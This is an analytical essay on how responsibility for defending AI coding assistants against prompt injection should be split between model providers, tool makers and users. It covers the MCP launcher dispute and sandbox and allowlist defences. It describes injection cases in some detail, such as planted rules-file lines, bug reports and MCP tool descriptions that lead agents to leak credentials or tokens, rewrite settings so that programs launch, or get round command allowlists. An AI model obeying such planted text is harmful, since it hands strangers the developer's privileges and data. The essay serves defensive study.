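# Who should defend coding assistants against prompt injection: model providers, tool makers or users

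## How outside text reaches a coding assistant and who controls each step

AI coding assistants are programs that use a large language model to write, change and run software for a developer. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides the history of these assistants into three generations. Tools from 2020 to 2022 completed the code a programmer was typing, and chat assistants then wrote code on request. Since 2024, agents have read whole projects, run commands, browsed the web and edited files with little supervision. Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex now work as agents.

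A coding assistant has to read a lot of text that its user did not write, including source files, documentation, bug reports, web pages and the output of other programs. Strangers can write to many of these places. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model reads as material for its task but follows as an instruction. In a chatbot, this usually produces a bad answer, which the user can discard. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injection in a coding assistant can run a command on the developer's machine. In the paper's tests of 2025 versions of Cursor and Copilot, between 41% and 84% of attacks succeeded.

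Three parties can act against prompt injection. The model provider trains the language model and offers it to others or in its own products. The tool maker builds the editor, plugin or command-line program that feeds text to the model and carries out its actions. The user is the developer who runs the assistant, often under settings an employer chose. Each can usually point to something another could have done, and people who work on the problem disagree about who is responsible for what.

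### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruiting software that instructs a model to score a CV and then pastes in the CV. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the application, the model may comply. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent it by passing the command and the data separately, so the database engine never executes the data.

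A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and untrusted content. It receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and replies by repeatedly predicting the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. His definition treats prompt injection as a mistake in building the application, which happens when developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as though the two were firmly separated.

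Model providers try to create a boundary by training models on markers that divide the sequence into roles, such as system (the standing instructions), user and tool output. They teach the model to treat tool output as information, never as commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether this boundary holds inside the model. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each role's markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on that activity.

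The next test used an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with published weights. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when everything was marked as the user's text. Style, which an attacker controls, therefore affected the classification more than the provider's markers did. The measure also predicted the success rate of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, which rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

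Better labels would help but would not solve the problem, because users want assistants to obey some of the text that arrives as data. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue informally that any fixed rule will either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant should act on the email if the approval is real. They don't estimate how many attacks would get through or how many legitimate requests would be blocked, so some defences could still be much better than others. Their argument is especially relevant to coding assistants, which read some project files specifically for instructions.

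### One request, step by step

A rules file is the simplest example. It contains a project's instructions for the assistant and usually loads automatically. Suppose a developer clones an open-source project, copying it to her machine. Most of its rules file is ordinary advice, such as which command runs the tests, but one line is an instruction to find her cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. An outsider added that line through a proposed change that the maintainers accepted without reading closely.

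At this point the line has not yet caused any harm, and anyone who opens the file can see it unless the attacker used characters that most editors do not display. The maintainers could have rejected it. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, recommends reviewing changes to rules files as strictly as changes to the systems that build and release software. The developer could read the file, and her employer could forbid projects that nobody has vetted.

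She starts her assistant, say Claude Code, in the project folder. Its maker, Anthropic, documents in some detail how text reaches it. The tool shows a trust dialog, which she must accept before the project's settings take effect, and she accepts because she came to work on the project. Before she types anything, the assistant loads the rules file, notes from earlier sessions and the names of any tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. Then she asks it to fix the failing tests.

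Her sentence is a small part of what the model receives. The tool fills the context window, all the text a model is given for one response, with its own instructions, the rules file, source files and command output. Anthropic says some of this never appears in the user's terminal. The tool maker also decides how to label each piece. According to Anthropic, Claude Code delivers the rules file as a user message directly after the system prompt. Even a model that respected role markers perfectly would therefore see the planted line marked as the user's. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar layout in assistants that let users attach files or web pages, where the attachment goes in as a message before the user's own.

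Only the tool handles every piece of text and can identify which file each piece came from. It could warn the user about a rules file that arrived with somebody else's project, or hold the file back until the user has read it. The user could also catch the line at this step, before any loss has occurred, but only by looking for it.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs on the developer's machine and sends the text over the network to the company's servers. The provider's systems then process all of it, including the planted line. Unless the tool maker passes on the rules file's history, the provider has no dependable way to know whether the developer, a colleague or a stranger wrote it. The provider can rely on the model's training and on any filter it runs over the traffic. If both fail, the model outputs a text request for the tool to run a command that uploads a file, but the upload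 doesn't happen unless the tool runs that command.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the "wrapper" that coordinates the model and tools is responsible for accepting the model's recommendations, because it is downstream of the model. This reasoning is persuasive for an upload that no test could need, but weaker when the harmful action looks routine. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could succeed without direct access to the terminal by placing harmful calls in source code that the developer would later run.

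The settings determine who checks the command. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer has to approve it. In auto mode, the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, a separate model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. By default, then, the last check in these sessions has moved from the user to Anthropic. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the assistant can reach. It could stop the upload even if that check failed, but on the developer's own machine, she or her employer has to turn it on.

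If nothing blocks the command, it runs with the developer's privileges. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude can do anything the developer can do from the command line. The credentials belong to the developer or her employer, so they lose first, and customers whose data the credentials unlock may lose as well. The provider and the tool maker risk their reputations, but the stolen accounts are not theirs. The command's output goes back into the context window and the cycle repeats, sometimes dozens of times for one request, with more outside text entering along the way.

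Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It holds privileges that the attacker lacks, and the attacker gets it to use them. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and wants designers to limit what a confused one can do. He cites a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. In the example, the assistant would lose access to the credentials once it read the stranger's file. Applied strictly, the rule would also restrict much ordinary coding work, since most projects contain code by strangers.

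### Who makes the model and who makes the tool

Claude Code is a simple case because Anthropic both trains the model and builds the tool, so it is responsible for both. It knows how the tool labels a rules file and can train the model on that exact layout. Extensions still involve third parties. Anthropic reviews MCP connectors before listing them in its directory, but it does not security-audit or manage any MCP server.

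The editor Cursor calls models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI according to the user's preference, as Willison (2025) noted in *Cursor* from the editor's security documentation. Cursor composes the prompt and decides which of the model's proposed commands it will run without asking, but only the provider can retrain the model. A developer who picks a different model may unknowingly strengthen or weaken one of her defences.

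Privacy terms can further limit what the provider can see. Zed, another editor that offers a choice of models, has a policy on this. Its *AI Privacy* says that its agreements with providers require them to retain no data for most of the models it hosts. Developers have good reason to want this, but it also means that with those models the provider cannot later examine the prompt that carried an attack.

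In the remaining arrangement, the user runs a free plugin on her own API key, a credential that bills her account with the model provider, so she deals with the provider directly. Anthropic states, for example, that when its desktop app runs on an outside provider, the user's agreement with that provider covers use of the model, while Anthropic's own terms cover the app. For a volunteer's plugin, the app's terms may be just an open-source licence. The volunteer decides how a rules file reaches the model and what happens to the model's proposals, quite possibly with no revenue and no security staff.

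Requests made with a user's own API key may still not go directly to the model provider. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *How to use cursor directly with only my model API?* explains that these requests still pass through Cursor's servers, because Cursor builds the final prompt there. Using your own key therefore changes who pays for the model but not who decides what it reads.

### Three tests for assigning a duty

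People who argue about who should prevent a harm usually appeal to knowledge, control or cost. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents that act for users on other companies' platforms, combines these and suggests that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. In the rules-file example, the provider, the tool maker and the developer each have part of the knowledge and part of the control. The provider is best placed to know how often its model follows planted text, the tool maker knows what went into the context window, and the developer knows that she got the project from a stranger an hour ago. The provider also shapes the model, the tool maker sets labels and permissions, and the developer decides whether to open the project at all.

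The cost test comes from law and economics, particularly the work of the American legal scholar and judge Guido Calabresi. In 1970 he proposed that accident law, apart from doing justice, should minimise the total cost of accidents, which Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) set out as the harm from accidents plus the costs of prevention, insurance and administration. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, summarises his view that the law should do this by spending less effort on finding fault and placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider". *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) uses the more common name, least-cost avoider, and defines it as the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost.

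In an invented example, checking rules files costs each developer 20 dollars' worth of time a year, and an equally effective warning in the tool costs 50,000 dollars a year to build and maintain. If the tool has 10,000 users, the checking costs 200,000 dollars a year, so the tool maker is the least-cost avoider. If the tool is a volunteer's plugin with 200 users, the checking costs only 4,000 dollars, so the users are the least-cost avoiders of the same flaw.

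The test is easiest to apply when one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. Defences against prompt injection do not fit that case exactly, because they let some attacks through. If the model follows 10% of planted instructions and the tool's controls miss 20% of the resulting actions, 2% of attacks succeed. That figure assumes that the two defences fail independently, which is doubtful when the second is also a language model. Each defence stops fewer additional attacks as the other improves, but it remains useful until the other is perfect. It is therefore more useful to ask who can make the next improvement with the least effort.

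Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also find that when neither party knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom a court will hold liable. Because care by one lowers the expected liability of both, each takes too little. In their model, fines for skipping a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows, give better incentives than liability after an accident. The model is meant for people who cannot bargain beforehand, such as two drivers about to collide. A volunteer and the strangers who download his plugin are much closer to that situation than an editor company and its AI model supplier, which can write a contract.

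Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied related reasoning to computer security in 2001, though without Calabresi's terms. *Why Information Security is Hard* uses fraud at cash machines as its leading example. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. The countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Anderson drew a general rule from it and other cases that trouble is likely where the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails.

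The developer with the cloned project is in roughly the position of the British bank customer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly observes that, with AI agents in general, the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability while the designer of the layer that caused the error is not. But it also concludes that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that spares any one of them encourages that party to do too little. This applies to users too, since a developer who could count on full compensation from the tool maker would have less reason to look at what she clones.

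## The case for placing the main duty on model providers and protocol authors

Many coding assistants use the same few models, and many connect to outside tools with the same MCP software. Supporters of this view want the makers of these shared parts to do most of the work of defending against prompt injection, because a fix there protects every product that uses them. If each product has to fix the problem for itself, hundreds of teams must do the same work, and the least skilled will do it badly or never learn that they should do it.

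As a hypothetical example, suppose the maintainers of a shared software kit would need 20 weeks to build a safer default, and each of the 200 products that use the kit would need one week to build its own protection. Leaving the work to the product teams would take 200 weeks in total instead of 20. If each team has a 95% chance of getting it right, about ten products would also stay vulnerable. However, a bad default in the kit would expose all 200.

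The argument for placing the duty on model providers depends less on cost, because only they can retrain the model. A volunteer who maintains a free plugin may not even be able to measure how often the model obeys planted text.

Supporters therefore want providers to train their models against injection and to publish the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that work in a stated test. A tool maker who doesn't know how often a model fails can't tell how strict her own controls need to be. Supporters also want providers to document known weaknesses. For instance, if a model tends to obey planted text labeled as coming from the user, makers of tools that load rules files under that label need to know. They want developers of shared software to make its default settings safe. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also gives model providers duties in its framework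 for dividing responsibility.

Training can lower the attack success rate, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. Ordinary software can be stricter because it can block a particular command from starting every time. In April 2026, a security company and Anthropic publicly disagreed over whether MCP's software should include such a restriction.

### How a configuration starts a program

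An MCP server is a program that gives an assistant tools or data, such as access to a database. Some servers run remotely and others run on the developer's own machine. For local servers, the protocol offers a connection called stdio. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client (here, the coding assistant) launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. The assistant gets the launch command and its arguments from a configuration, written much as a developer would type them in a terminal.

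The official software kits start whatever command the configuration contains. The technical part of OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that the kit detects whether the command is an MCP server only after starting it. If it isn't, the kit returns an error, but the command has already run.

None of this requires a language model. The behaviour becomes dangerous when an untrusted person can influence the configuration, and OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways this happened. Some web applications let visitors enter a command on a settings page. Others restricted the commands, but the researchers bypassed the restrictions. A few hid the local option from the page but still accepted it in a network request. The fourth way was prompt injection, in which planted text led a coding assistant to change its own configuration.

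The overlap with prompt injection is therefore only partial. A model that never obeyed planted text would still leave the web applications exposed, and a safer launcher would not stop an injected assistant from running harmful commands in the terminal.

### What OX Security found and proposed

OX Security sells software security tools, including one that now detects this pattern in customers' code. Its researchers began work in November 2025, contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published on 15 April. They ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. They also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP registries, the catalogues people install servers from, and nine accepted it.

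OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that the 200,000 figure is extrapolated from the servers the researchers found on public addresses. Download counts include automated builds and repeat installations, so they are a poor measure of how many people were at risk.

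The summary also lists ten CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Only one is for a coding assistant, the editor Windsurf. Malicious web content could make Windsurf add a server to its own configuration, and the server's command then ran without the developer's approval. OX calls this a zero-click attack, although in its demonstration the developer first visited the attacker's website and copied a prompt from it.

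OX found the same weakness in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but these four required at least one user action before the configuration changed. OX says the vendors therefore regarded the behaviour as expected, and none of its reports on the four led to a CVE. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own security tool, quotes Google's reply on Gemini CLI as "Known issue, no CVE, no fix planned near-term." Cursor reportedly answered that the user must accept the edit. OX objects that a user could accept it without knowing what it contained. Cursor already had a CVE for a related flaw reported by other researchers, so the vendors have not ruled out CVEs for all flaws of this kind.

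OX proposed four changes to Anthropic:

- The kits would start only servers described in a fixed manifest, in place of any command string.
- An allowlist, meaning a list of permitted commands, would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to set a flag marked as dangerous before a kit accepted a local configuration with changing arguments.
- Marketplaces would require each server to have a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

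According to OX, a manifest rule or an allowlist in the official kits would instantly protect every project downstream, though a product would gain nothing until its maintainers adopted the new version and its users updated. Even so, that one change would have replaced the separate repairs OX sought through more than 30 disclosures. VentureBeat also notes that a company can patch one affected product and then set up another with the same default.

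Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure that recurs across so many independent implementations is no longer a developer's mistake. Merritt Baer, the security chief of Enkrypt AI, had warned in January that MCP was repeating an old error by shipping with insecure defaults.

### Which words are Anthropic's

Anthropic did not adopt the proposals. OX reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", and VentureBeat said on 1 May that this was the only word the company had explicitly said on the record. Anthropic had issued no separate public statement and did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

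flyingpenguin's post quotes a longer reply, which it presents as Anthropic's response to OX after the January contact. The reply describes the behaviour as an explicit part of how local servers work and adds that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". If the quotation is accurate, "secure default" is Anthropic's own phrase, though VentureBeat treats it as part of OX's characterisation.

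The most widely repeated statement is that developers are responsible for sanitising input, which means checking it and removing anything dangerous. It comes from the Q&A in OX's report, where OX summarises Anthropic's position in its own words, and VentureBeat attributes it to OX. Other accounts don't make clear that the wording is OX's. Zealynx's *Anthropic MCP SDK Vulnerability (April 2026)* (2026), for example, prints almost the same wording in quotation marks as Anthropic's response. Among the vendor replies that flyingpenguin quotes, only LangChain's assigns this job to the application's author. LangChain's software adapts MCP for use in other applications.

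Anthropic may well agree with the statement. But in the words credibly traced to it, Anthropic says that the launcher has a secure default, not that developers must sanitise input. Calling the default secure describes the launcher without assigning developers a duty.

The protocol's documents come closer to the second. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox" and makes anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges responsible for enforcing that isolation. The security company Cantina says the project's guidance treats setting up a local server as a risk of arbitrary code execution that calls for consent, transparency and sandboxing.

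These are the positions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, which Anthropic donated to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. OX made its report a month later and addressed its demands mainly to Anthropic. The donation complicates any duty on "protocol authors" because Anthropic designed the launcher but the foundation now governs it, and the law treats stewards of open-source software differently from companies that sell products.

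### What has changed since the dispute

Anthropic's one visible response came before OX published. Nine days after the first contact, according to VentureBeat, it updated a security document to advise caution with local adapters. The researchers said this "didn't fix anything". Rees thought it was a meaningful step but said that guidance is no substitute for a control in the design.

A new version of the specification followed on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no revision that restricts which program a local configuration can start, and the client still launches that program as a subprocess. The release's security changes mostly concerned authorisation, such as how a client avoids using its credentials with the wrong login service.

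The project's current plans don't include OX's changes either. The roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026), updated on 16 November, sets the next release for 30 March 2027. The maintainers plan to rework how messages travel to and from local servers but keep the subprocess. The roadmap allows for work it doesn't list, so they could still add a restriction on launching.

A change to the protocol would most likely begin in the Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group. The group's stated scope includes how clients can verify the programs they start, signed statements of a server's identity, and isolation for local servers. Those topics are close to OX's ideas about manifests and signatures. However, the group vets proposals and passes them to other groups, and does not write the rules itself.

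The kits have spread further. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads above 400 million, a fourfold increase during the year, and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion across their best-supported kits. As use grows, an upstream fix becomes more valuable, but a change that broke existing servers would also disrupt more people.

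### Could the protocol restrict what it launches?

The main reply to OX is that a local launcher exists to run commands. A developer's own unpublished script can be a valid MCP server, but no general protocol could recognise it as safe, and even a familiar program can do harm when given the wrong arguments. FastMCP, another project that builds on the protocol, told OX that starting a subprocess was the intended design and not a vulnerability.

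VentureBeat sets out the fuller argument on Anthropic's behalf. Anyone who can write to the configuration file can already run commands on that machine, so the launcher gives them no new power. Restricting the launcher would either break legitimate servers or move the attack into a program it still allowed. A standard also becomes somewhat less general once it limits what people may run. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that MCP's maintainers see the protocol as one layer, with gateways, policy systems and identity controls around it.

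OX answers that "Shifting responsibility to implementers does not transfer the risk." Its best evidence is Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Flowise's developers knew about the danger, so they permitted only certain commands and stripped out special characters. The researchers still ran a command of their choice through one of the permitted programs. If a team that understood the problem failed to contain it, many less careful teams will fail too.

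The Flowise case also weakens OX's proposal for an allowlist. The programs Flowise permitted were ordinary ones that many MCP servers need, and an official list that included them would leave the same vulnerability unless it also restricted their arguments. That would take much more work and block more legitimate servers. OX has not shown that a list could stop the attack and still be loose enough for developers to keep using the protocol.

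The other proposals would probably do more for web applications than for coding assistants. A flag marked as dangerous would alert a programmer who doesn't realise that connecting a public settings page to the launcher will let visitors run commands. But people expect a coding assistant to start servers of their own choosing, so its maker would set the flag, and the attack on Windsurf would still work. A manifest would help against that attack only if the assistant could not rewrite the manifest as easily as the configuration. Signatures establish who published a server, which makes impostors easier to catch, but a verified developer can still publish something harmful.

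Anthropic's argument about authority also has a gap. It assumes that whoever writes to the configuration is entitled to run commands, and prompt injection makes that assumption false. Windsurf had permission to edit the file, but the stranger whose web page it was reading did not. This is the confused deputy problem again, and calling the file trusted does not solve it.

The reply also doesn't explain what would be wrong with the flag. A launcher with an opt-in could still start every program it starts now. Existing products would have needed a small change to their code, but the July release broke compatibility in larger ways to make remote servers easier to run at scale. At least for careless web developers, the flag looks like an easy improvement that only the kit makers can make for everyone.

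The protocol's authors can also set rules for tool makers without changing the launcher, and they have done so once. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a final standard, covers tools that install local servers with one click. Before running anything, such a tool must show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve it. These requirements would answer OX's complaint about users who accept edits they cannot see, if tool makers also applied them to configuration changes that the assistant makes itself. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may still approve a malicious command, and that tool makers may implement the controls incorrectly.

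## The case for placing the main duty on tool makers

Regardless of any changes to MCP's launcher or the model's training, the tool maker decides which of the model's proposed actions the program carries out. If the tool cannot read the cloud credentials or cannot reach an unknown server, the upload in the rules-file example fails even if the text completely fools the model, whichever model the user chose. This is the main reason to give tool makers the largest share of the work.

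David C wants designers to limit what a confused model can do, and to treat the worst case as giving an attacker direct use of the model's tools. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. OpenAI, which trains models and builds Codex, also wants designers to limit the effect of successful manipulation. It compares an agent to a customer service worker, who regularly meets people trying to mislead them and so needs limited powers.

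Liu and colleagues describe prompt injection in coding assistants as a problem of system security, no longer of model safety. Their attacks worked with models from more than one provider, which they take as evidence that the flaw lies in the assistants' architecture. But the result would be much the same if every model of mid-2025 were easy to fool, so it doesn't settle where the flaw lies.

Liu and colleagues ask the most of coding assistant vendors, who they say should handle outside text more robustly, put clearer boundaries around sensitive actions, and choose safer defaults when the source of an instruction is uncertain. Vendors should also run disclosure programmes and be open about patches. Developers should not blindly trust imported rules files, should consider keeping the assistant away from sensitive files, and should watch what it does. Researchers should test assistants in realistic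 coding work, measure their actions as well as their text, and find out which defences help in practice. Liu and colleagues don't rank these duties, but a developer can keep an assistant away from sensitive files much more easily if the tool has a setting for it.

### IDEsaster and "Secure for AI"

The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months looking for flaws in AI code editors and the assistants that plug into them. He found more than 30, of which 24 received CVEs (The Hacker News, 2025). His count does not include attacks on real users. He named the collection IDEsaster, after IDE (integrated development environment). The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed and Cline, and several of his attack methods worked on every AI editor he tested.

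In these attacks, planted text misled the model, the assistant took an action that needed no approval, and that action triggered an ordinary editor feature. For example, many editors let a project's settings specify which program to run for a routine job. This was convenient when only programmers edited the settings, but once an assistant could edit them too, a stranger's text could lead it to specify a harmful program, which the editor would then run. Other attacks used features that automatically fetch files from the web, and sent private data out with the request.

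Editor makers already knew that such settings were risky. VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor, ignores them in folders the user hasn't trusted (VS Code, *Workspace Trust*). This protects against settings that arrive with the project, but an assistant can write new ones after the user has trusted the folder. By default, many of the products let the assistant edit project files without asking.

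Marzouk says that AI editors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model" and treat its features as safe because they have been there for years. He proposes a principle he calls "Secure for AI", under which a product should not only be secure by design and by default but also account for how its AI components could be abused. A company adding an agent to an editor would have to check what each existing feature could do if a stranger's text triggered it. A model provider can't easily do that for every editor that calls its model.

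The finding also divides the tool maker's duty between the maker of the base layer and the company that adds the agent. Resilient Cyber, which interviewed Marzouk, traces the flaws to a base layer that Cursor, Copilot and other products share, so the argument for fixing shared parts applies here too. The company that adds the agent should still bear more of the duty, because its change made the old features dangerous.

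### What GitHub found in VS Code

In *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, published by Microsoft-owned GitHub, a security researcher describes trying to make the agent mode of GitHub's own Copilot do something harmful without the user's confirmation. He planted instructions in a public bug report and then asked Copilot about the report, as any developer might.

He found three ways to do it. The tool for fetching web pages skipped confirmation for trusted sites, but it misread some addresses and treated an outside site as trusted. A small built-in browser, meant for testing local pages, would also open external ones without asking. Either could send a stranger the user's GitHub token, which gives access to the account. The third way was through the editing tool, which saved each change to the file before the user could choose to keep or undo it. When the researcher's text led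 the agent to alter a settings file, VS Code reloaded the settings and started a program of his choice before he could respond.

VS Code's developers fixed all three flaws in the editor. Both web tools now ask before opening a new address. The developers stopped the agent from editing files outside the project and were working on a confirmation step for sensitive files. None of these changes required a better model. The researcher thought Claude Sonnet 4 was the most thoroughly trained to resist such attacks of the models he tried, but he could still trick it reliably. Newer models have replaced it, but the editing tool would have saved files too early with any model.

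### The available protections

Workspace trust applies before the assistant starts. VS Code now opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits the terminal, automated tasks, debugging, many extensions and any project settings that could run code. A developer can then look through the project without its code running automatically. Restricted Mode also disables agents, so she can't use the assistant, though she may have opened the project to work with it. Trusting the folder restores the assistant and, according to VS Code, also lets MCP servers listed in the project start without separate approval.

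Protecting settings files blocks the route that many of Marzouk's attacks took. Cursor lets its agent change most project files freely but requires approval for configuration files. Developers seldom need an assistant to edit those, so the approval requests rarely interrupt them. But a terminal command can often change the same file. VS Code's makers say their version is not guaranteed to stop changes by commands and other tools, and its automatic approval modes can bypass the check altogether.

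A command allowlist lists the terminal commands that may run without the developer's approval. By default, VS Code runs common read-only commands automatically and requires approval for ones that delete files, which saves the developer many interruptions. But VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls this "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because the editor can misread a command and an attacker can disguise one.

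Some tools also keep a list of forbidden commands. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven AI agents, most of them coding tools. One of them, Hermes, blocks twelve kinds of catastrophic command even after the user has turned approvals off. It also undoes common ways of disguising commands before checking for 47 other dangerous patterns. These checks should prevent many accidents, but a determined attacker can look for a wording that the list doesn't cover.

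The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to a command and any program it starts, without having to interpret the command and even if the user approved it. A sandbox can therefore contain an attack in which the assistant writes harmful code into a test and the developer later asks the assistant to run it. The sandbox doesn't help if the developer runs the test herself in an ordinary terminal.

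Sandboxes take a lot of work to build. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that a native one takes several thousand lines of code, and each operating system needs its own version. VS Code's sandbox is still in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. Zed's sandbox requires extra software on Linux and Windows. In both editors, some of the assistant's tools run outside the sandbox and rely on permission checks.

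Network limits make stolen data harder to send out. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, has a built-in firewall. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes how an organisation's administrators can set one list of permitted addresses for all their projects. Somebody has to maintain the list, and a missing entry can stop the agent from downloading a package it needs. Data can also leave through a permitted site, for example if the agent posts a password in a public comment on GitHub. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, switching on the editor's sandbox leaves outgoing connections open until the user restricts them separately.

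The most thorough designs keep untrusted text away from powerful actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes one for Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents automatically on software projects. Its designers assume that the agent will misbehave:

- The agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment, that holds no passwords or access tokens. Separate trusted programs hold them and make the authenticated requests.
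- It can read the project on GitHub but cannot change it there directly. It can only queue proposed changes, such as a comment or a pull request (a proposed change to the code).
- After the agent has stopped, ordinary code checks the queue. It drops any kind of change that the workflow's author did not permit, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted content.

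GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and much else from the machine, so the designers had to give the container read-only access to many of the machine's files and hide selected ones. The queue also suits overnight jobs better than work where a developer wants to see each change take effect.

CaMeL applies the idea more generally. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) explains that a CaMeL agent cannot directly perform any action with outside effects. It must first get a temporary pass from a separate program that follows fixed rules. The paper concludes that planted text can then no longer widen the agent's permissions. This is a strong guarantee, but planted text could still lead an agent to misuse permissions it legitimately has, for instance by writing a subtle flaw into a file it was asked to edit.

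### How far the tools differ

In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Huang, Huang and Milani Fard compared seven products in November 2025. They connected each one to a malicious MCP server whose tool descriptions contained hidden instructions, then made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. They tried four attacks this way. "Partial" means the attack ran with warnings or limits.

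| Product | Read private files | Log the user's activity | Show a disguised link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
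| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Results differ widely between the tools, but only partly because of the tool makers' work. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue kept the private files safe because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to read them. Cursor ran with its default mix of models, so its poor results could be due to the models as well as the editor. The model's refusals also explain most of the safe results for remote scripts. Huang and colleagues consider this reliance on the model a critical gap. The results for the disguised link show the effect of tool design more clearly, because the two terminal programs could not display one.

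The rankings are also questionable. Huang and colleagues name Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure, although Cline ran the remote script and their own review of published reports had rated it high risk. They did not test sandboxes, and they used Cursor 1.6, whereas Cursor's *Terminal* gives 2.0 as the earliest version with the sandbox on macOS.

Defaults may now be the most important difference between tools. Cursor runs terminal commands in a sandbox that blocks unauthorised file and network access unless the user changes the setting, and Codex also uses a sandbox by default. Claude Code and VS Code have sandboxes that users must turn on. Barbaste and colleagues found no operating-system sandbox in Hermes, OpenCode, Pi or Mistral's Vibe. If Cursor and Codex can ship with a sandbox running, their large competitors will find it hard to argue that developers wouldn't accept one. *The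 Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that coding agents still lack several critical defences and that every agent it examined had only partial monitoring.

### Does containment cost too much?

Tool makers have already traded some protection for convenience. GitHub's rules for hosted agents let traffic to MCP servers bypass the firewall automatically, to balance security with usability. GitHub also recommends starting most projects with a sandbox policy loose enough to install packages and push code, and tightening it when, for example, sensitive folders are nearby. A strict policy would cause few problems on a project whose tests run offline, but it could make the assistant close to useless on one that downloads packages from many places.

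But containment can also make an assistant more useful, because a cautious tool without a sandbox has to keep asking permission to run commands. Cursor runs sandboxed commands automatically because they stay confined to the project, and Anthropic promotes sandboxing as a way to reduce permission prompts. Developers give up some access in return for fewer interruptions, which many would probably prefer. This argument gives less support to designs that queue every change, which make most sense for agents that run unattended.

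### What if the protections have flaws of their own?

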